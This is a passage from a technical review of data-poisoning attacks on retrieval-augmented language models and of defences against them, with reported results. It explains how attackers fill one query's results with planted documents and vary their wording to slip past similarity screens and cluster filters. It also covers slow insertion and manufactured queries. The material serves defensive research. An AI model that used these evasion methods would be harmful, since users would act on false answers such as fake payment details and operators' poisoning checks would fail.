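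That condition is uncertain, partly because the test was small. Some of the five harmless queries for each attack may also have been close to the attack's subject, since Thornton attributes the unwanted retrievals to harmless queries that contain security-related words. A document retrieved for five questions about logins and access rights might be a hub only for that topic. A test with a few hundred questions on unrelated subjects would settle this.

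Because the two signals respond to opposite behaviour, an operator can run both on the same search results and review documents that score high on either. The extra work is mainly in choosing the sensitive queries, since the score can detect narrow poison only for questions included in that list. ToxicRAG's running example is a false claim about who played a part in a 1995 film, and a company would have no reason to include a question about that.

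Questions about paying suppliers are a more obvious target. The genuine page with a supplier's bank details would also score close to 1, because it is rarely retrieved for other questions, so the score can't be used to distinguish it from a false one. The score can be used to produce a short list of the pages that answer payment questions, and staff can check the account numbers on those pages against the finance department's records.

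## Groups of documents that are each retrieved rarely

A breadth monitor scores each document separately, so it is unlikely to detect coordinated poisoning, such as ten planted pages that fill one question's top ten. Suppose it flags any document that at least four of 5,570 sentinels retrieve. If the same three sentinels retrieve all ten planted pages, each page has a hit rate of 0.05%, and the monitor flags none of them.

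Pathak and Sharma excluded attacks that use several documents when they tested their screening system. They tested such attacks in a second paper, from August 2026, and concluded that no screen of this type can stop them.

### Filling one query's top ten

The second paper uses the same mix of 100,000 documents on finance, medicine and science. The simulated attacker knew the embedding model, the sentinels and the cut-off. Ten planted documents took an average of 9.96 of the target query's ten places, and in 99% of cases the screen admitted all ten. When the attacker planted only three or five documents, all of them took places. Pathak and Sharma argue that an attacker would not need more documents for a larger store, because the planted documents only have to beat the best existing matches for one question.

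Those documents were embeddings without text. The researchers then wrote planted documents as ordinary prose and gave the search results to a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The documents again passed the screen and filled all ten places. The model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target queries, and never did so when the documents were absent. The claim was a made-up code, so the 88% may not apply to false claims that contradict what a model has already learned.

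An attacker doesn't need to plant every passage retrieved for a query. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested two defences that look for agreement among the retrieved passages. With five passages per query, the attacker's answer got through 23% of the time when one passage was planted, 52% when two were, and 59% when three were. Two planted passages that agree can outweigh three genuine ones that differ from each other.

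#### Which queries are most exposed

A planted document has to resemble a question closely to be retrieved for it, so sentinels near that question tend to retrieve the document too. If the question is on a subject with many sentinels, the document gets many hits and the screen catches it. A document planted on a subject that people rarely ask about gets few hits because few sentinels are nearby.

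Pathak and Sharma checked this by scoring one closely matching document for each of 10,200 queries. The screen let through 61% of the documents aimed at queries far from the average query and 38% of those aimed at queries near it. Overall, it let through 51% on this store and 90% on a second store of general web text.

Good coverage is only a partial defence, because the group attack worked about equally well on central and outlying queries after small adjustments to the documents.

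### Checks on groups of documents

Since documents planted for one question support the same answer, a defender can look for new documents that resemble one another. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested this on groups of six passages that gave the same false answer in different words. A filter that counted shared words caught every group of near-identical copies but none of the reworded groups. Comparing embeddings worked better, but at a cost in false alarms:

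| Similarity cut-off | Reworded groups caught | Legitimate same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Attackers have a reason to vary the wording even if nobody filters out copies. When Lee and Kim placed the six passages among a model's search results, the model gave the false answer 23% of the time if the passages were reworded and 4% if they were nearly identical. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) divides a false claim among several plausible documents, which makes the claim hard to find by reading each document alone.

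#### Scanning the whole store for groups

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, search an entire store for groups of similar documents. Their scanner links each document to the ten most similar ones, keeps only the unusually strong links, and flags any three or more documents that are all linked to one another. Averaged over six collections, it flagged about 2% of legitimate documents and missed 6% of those planted by a standard version of PoisonedRAG.

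An attacker who knew how the scanner worked could make the planted documents less alike, and the scanner then missed 96% of them. Optimising the documents to differ from one another made them less effective, so the attack's success rate with no defence in place fell from 49% to 39%. But the scanner only reduced it further to 37%.

The false-positive rate of 1.8% means removing about 48,000 legitimate documents from the Natural Questions collection, which has 2.68 million. Search quality hardly changed, which Jin and colleagues attribute to overlap between documents. Relying on that overlap is riskier for a company. The 362 non-disclosure agreements in the earlier example would probably form such groups, but each is the only record of a separate deal.

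#### Shared sentinels

Pathak and Sharma built two group-level checks for new documents and set each to flag about 1% of legitimate documents from bulk uploads on one topic. One measures how similar a document is to others in the same batch. It caught every document in the simplest version of the attack but missed documents that the attacker had made less alike.

Such documents still have to appear for the same question, so the same nearby sentinels tend to retrieve them. The other check therefore counts how many sentinels a document shares with the rest of its batch. An attacker who adapted to both checks still held an average of 4.5 of the ten places, and 7.8 on the store of general web text.

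Stricter settings left the 4.5 places unchanged at every false-positive rate up to 10%. The places disappeared only when the check flagged any shared sentinel, which also flagged every legitimate upload on a single topic. Changing the number of sentinels had more effect. Cutting it to a fifth roughly doubled the attacker's share.

The figure of 4.5 depends heavily on the setup, though. When Pathak and Sharma rebuilt the test for five embedding models, the attacker kept between 7.6 and 9.3 places. On BGE-large, which had given 4.5 in the main test, the attacker kept 8.8. Pathak and Sharma attribute the difference to setting new cut-offs for each model. The checks did not stop the attack in any version of the test.

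Group checks also need access to the whole group. Large stores often divide their documents among several machines. If each machine checks only its own uploads and receives at most one planted document, none can detect the group. Slow uploads from different accounts cause a similar problem. Pathak and Sharma's first paper proposes watching for many documents that gather in one region over time while each stays below the cut-off, but it reports no test of this.

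### A limit on tests at entry

Pathak and Sharma argue that a cleverer check would not solve the problem. They consider every test that uses only the embeddings of a batch of new documents and the sentinels. Let A be the probability distribution of attack batches and B that of legitimate batches of the same size. Then any such test satisfies

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B).

TV stands for total variation distance. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

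TV(A, B) = max over E of |A(E) − B(E)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

Suppose batches come in three types, depending on how similar their documents are:

| Type of batch | Share of legitimate batches | Share of attack batches |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60% | 50% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Tight | 10% | 20% |

A test that flags tight batches has a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a difference of 10 percentage points. Flagging medium batches as well raises these to 50% and 40%, which leaves the difference unchanged. No other choice of batches gives a larger difference, so the total variation distance is 0.1. Recall therefore cannot exceed 11% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The highest achievable recall at that rate is 2%, from flagging one tight batch in ten at random, so the bound can be well above what any test achieves.

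Let F be the set of batches that set off the alarm. Recall is A(F) and the false-positive rate is B(F). The total variation distance between A and B is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set, so recall cannot exceed the false-positive rate by more than this distance. If the test involves chance, its recall and false-positive rate are averages over several such sets, so the bound still holds.

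Nothing in this proof is specific to documents or embeddings. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used the same distance to limit how well any detector can recognise AI-written text. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives their result as

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

so a distance of 0.1 would limit the AUC to 0.595.

A reply to that work, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), shows that the distance grows quickly towards 1 as the detector receives more samples from the same source. Likewise, if an operator could link 50 uploaded batches to one account, even a small difference between attack and legitimate batches would become visible. An attacker can avoid this by using a new account for each batch.

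### How much the limit shows

The bound restricts a defender only if the distance is small. At a distance of 0.9, it would allow a test to catch 91% of attacks with 1% false positives, so the argument depends on the evidence that the distance is close to zero.

That evidence comes from a classifier that Pathak and Sharma trained on thousands of attack and legitimate batches. It used the screening score, the two group-level measures and several other properties of each batch. Its performance depended on which legitimate batches it had to tell apart from attacks:

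| Legitimate batches | AUC |
|---|---|
| Found in the store, including thinly covered niche topics | 1.00 |
| Constructed at the same locations as the attack | 0.46 |

The researchers built the batches in the bottom row by taking groups of real documents on one topic and placing their embeddings where an attacker's documents could pass the screen. They say a legitimate uploader of niche material would produce the same kind of batch. However, the classifier perfectly separated the real niche topics in their own store from attacks, so those topics did not resemble the constructed batches. The 0.46 is the result to expect if legitimate uploads land in those places, but it is not evidence that any do.

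Their group-level checks also suggest that the distance between attacks and ordinary uploads is large. At the settings that worked best for the attacker, the shared-sentinel check flagged more than half of the planted documents, though it was set to flag only about 1% of ordinary same-topic uploads. The bound then implies a distance of at least about 0.5 between attacks and those uploads.

#### What a failed classifier can prove

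Even for the constructed uploads, the classifier's failure does not prove that every test would fail. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) explains that any classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance. The true distance exceeds that bound by twice the gap between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible error rate. A classifier that does no better than guessing gives a lower bound of about zero, which is compatible with any true distance. Pathak and Sharma treat their classifier's result as an upper limit on what any test could achieve. The classifier had plenty of data and a wide range of measurements, so its failure is good evidence that other tests would fail too, but a better classifier might still succeed.

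The limit also covers only tests on embeddings, so it does not apply to checks of the text itself. For example, a language model that reads ten new pages might notice that all of them give the same unfamiliar account number for a supplier.

#### How common niche uploads are

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught only 4.2% of attacks. This detection rate depends on how many constructed batches the researchers included among the legitimate ones. The classifier flagged 1% of all legitimate batches but 3.8% of the constructed ones. If nearly all false alarms came from constructed batches, these made up about 26% of all legitimate batches (1%/3.8%).

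Suppose a test can recognise the locations that attackers use, but cannot distinguish attacks from legitimate uploads there. If such uploads make up a share w of all legitimate batches, the best recall at a false-positive rate of α is α/w, up to a maximum of 100%. With α at 1%, this gives:

| Share of legitimate batches that look like attacks | Best recall |
|---|---|
| 26% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
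| 1% or less | 100% |

An operator who rarely receives such uploads could therefore hold all of them for review and catch every attack of this kind. In the 26% case, the distance between attacks and the whole legitimate stream would be 0.74, so the bound would allow 75% recall. Recall is low in that case because lookalikes are common and the operator accepts few false alarms, not because the overall distance is near zero.

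There are no published figures on how common these uploads are in working systems. An operator can estimate the share by running the test on past uploads from known authors.

### Detection by query demand

Entry checks have to judge documents before anyone has searched for them. Pathak and Sharma propose testing documents after people have run searches, because the limit on entry checks doesn't apply to a test that also uses real queries. Their detector looks for a query whose results are mostly new documents that almost no other query retrieves.

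In the earlier example, the launch page for the expenses system had high query demand because staff retrieved it with many different questions. Ten planted pages about one supplier's bank account have almost no query demand, because they rarely appear except when someone asks how to pay that supplier.

The demand detector reverses the breadth signal by treating narrow retrieval as suspicious. Thornton's query pattern differential does the same, but it needs a list of sensitive questions. Most legitimate documents are rarely retrieved too, so the demand detector also requires the documents to be recent and to dominate one query's results.

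Pathak and Sharma tested it on attacks against 300 target queries, mixed with 300 new legitimate uploads. It caught every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for the best entry-time test. It also raised no alarm on the 714 legitimate queries that retrieved some of those legitimate uploads.

The comparison with 4.2% is uneven, however, because the entry-time classifier was tested on uploads constructed to look like attacks, while the demand detector was tested on new uploads about subjects that people were already asking about. A legitimate upload that hardly anyone needs would be a harder case for the demand detector. Suppose the company adds the manual for a new machine, which the system cuts into ten chunks, and one engineer asks a question about it. All ten results are new and no other query retrieves them, just as in an attack. The published test does not show how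 often this would cause a false alarm. The entry screen is also weakest on rarely asked questions, so both methods may perform poorly on the same subjects.

The detector also works only if someone asks the target question. It runs as a periodic check on recent searches, so if one employee asks where to send a payment and acts on the answer, the alarm may come too late. Running the check before the model answers would avoid this, but would delay each query.

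Pathak and Sharma list several ways an attacker could weaken the signal, though they do not test them:

- **Popular targets:** real demand for a popular question can hide the planted group, although the attacker may win fewer places.
- **Several targets:** a group that appears for a handful of questions looks less narrow.
- **Slow insertion:** documents that enter gradually may no longer count as recent when the attack takes effect.
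- **Manufactured queries:** an attacker who can use the system can send queries that create false demand.

Counting distinct users instead of distinct queries would make false demand harder to create, but the operator would have to record who asked what.

Checking who uploaded the documents is another way around the limit. Pathak and Sharma suggest admitting groups of similar documents only from trusted sources. However, *Bounded Provisional Visibility* cites a test in which attacks by an insider with valid credentials succeeded as often as attacks with no defence in place.

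### Clusters within one query's results

Some defences look for planted groups after the search but before the model answers, and need no upload dates or record of past queries. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters of similar texts. It then discards the most suspicious cluster of at least three documents, treating clusters as more suspicious if they are large, tight and close to the question.

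Planted documents do cluster. In 896 of 900 test cases, they were closer to one another than to the legitimate results. With five planted documents per query, Contriever as the retriever and Llama-2-13B as the language model, the defence gave these results on one question set:

| Attack | Success without GuardRAG | Success with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 6% |
| Documents split into two groups | 76% | 6% |
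| Designed with knowledge of GuardRAG | 77% | 23% |

Like the group checks at entry, GuardRAG works less well when the attacker makes the documents less alike. It also does worse when legitimate documents agree. When Jiao and colleagues added several paraphrases of correct passages to results that contained no poison, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In one example, a user asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. GuardRAG put five planted passages and four correct ones into the same cluster and removed all nine. The model still answered correctly, but with no supporting evidence.

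These tests left room for legitimate documents among the ten candidates. If an attacker filled all ten, removing the cluster could leave the model with no documents. It might then reply "I don't know", which is better than giving a false account number but still leaves the user without an answer.

Li, Guo and Xu tested a similar defence, CoordGuard, with up to three planted passages among five results. Its strictest version removes the highest-scoring group whenever one forms. This cut the attack's success rate from 58% to 17% but removed passages for about 90% of harmless queries. Accuracy without an attack fell from 33% to 19%. A more cautious version kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33% of attacks succeed. Across seven embedding models, the score separated attacked queries from harmless ones with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.74, because genuine passages about the same fact also form groups.

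*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses each retrieved document as a new query. Planted documents tend to retrieve one another, so their results resemble those of the original query. When Li, Guo and Xu reproduced this method, it reduced attack success to 18%, but accuracy without an attack was only 22%, so it has much the same trade-off between security and accuracy.

Li, Guo and Xu suggest adding other signals, including statistics on how documents are used, which query demand could supply. In the Macungie example, the correct passages might have been in the store for years and been retrieved for other questions about the area, while the planted ones would be new and be retrieved for only one question. Removing only the cluster's new, narrowly retrieved members might have preserved the correct evidence. None of these papers tests that combination.
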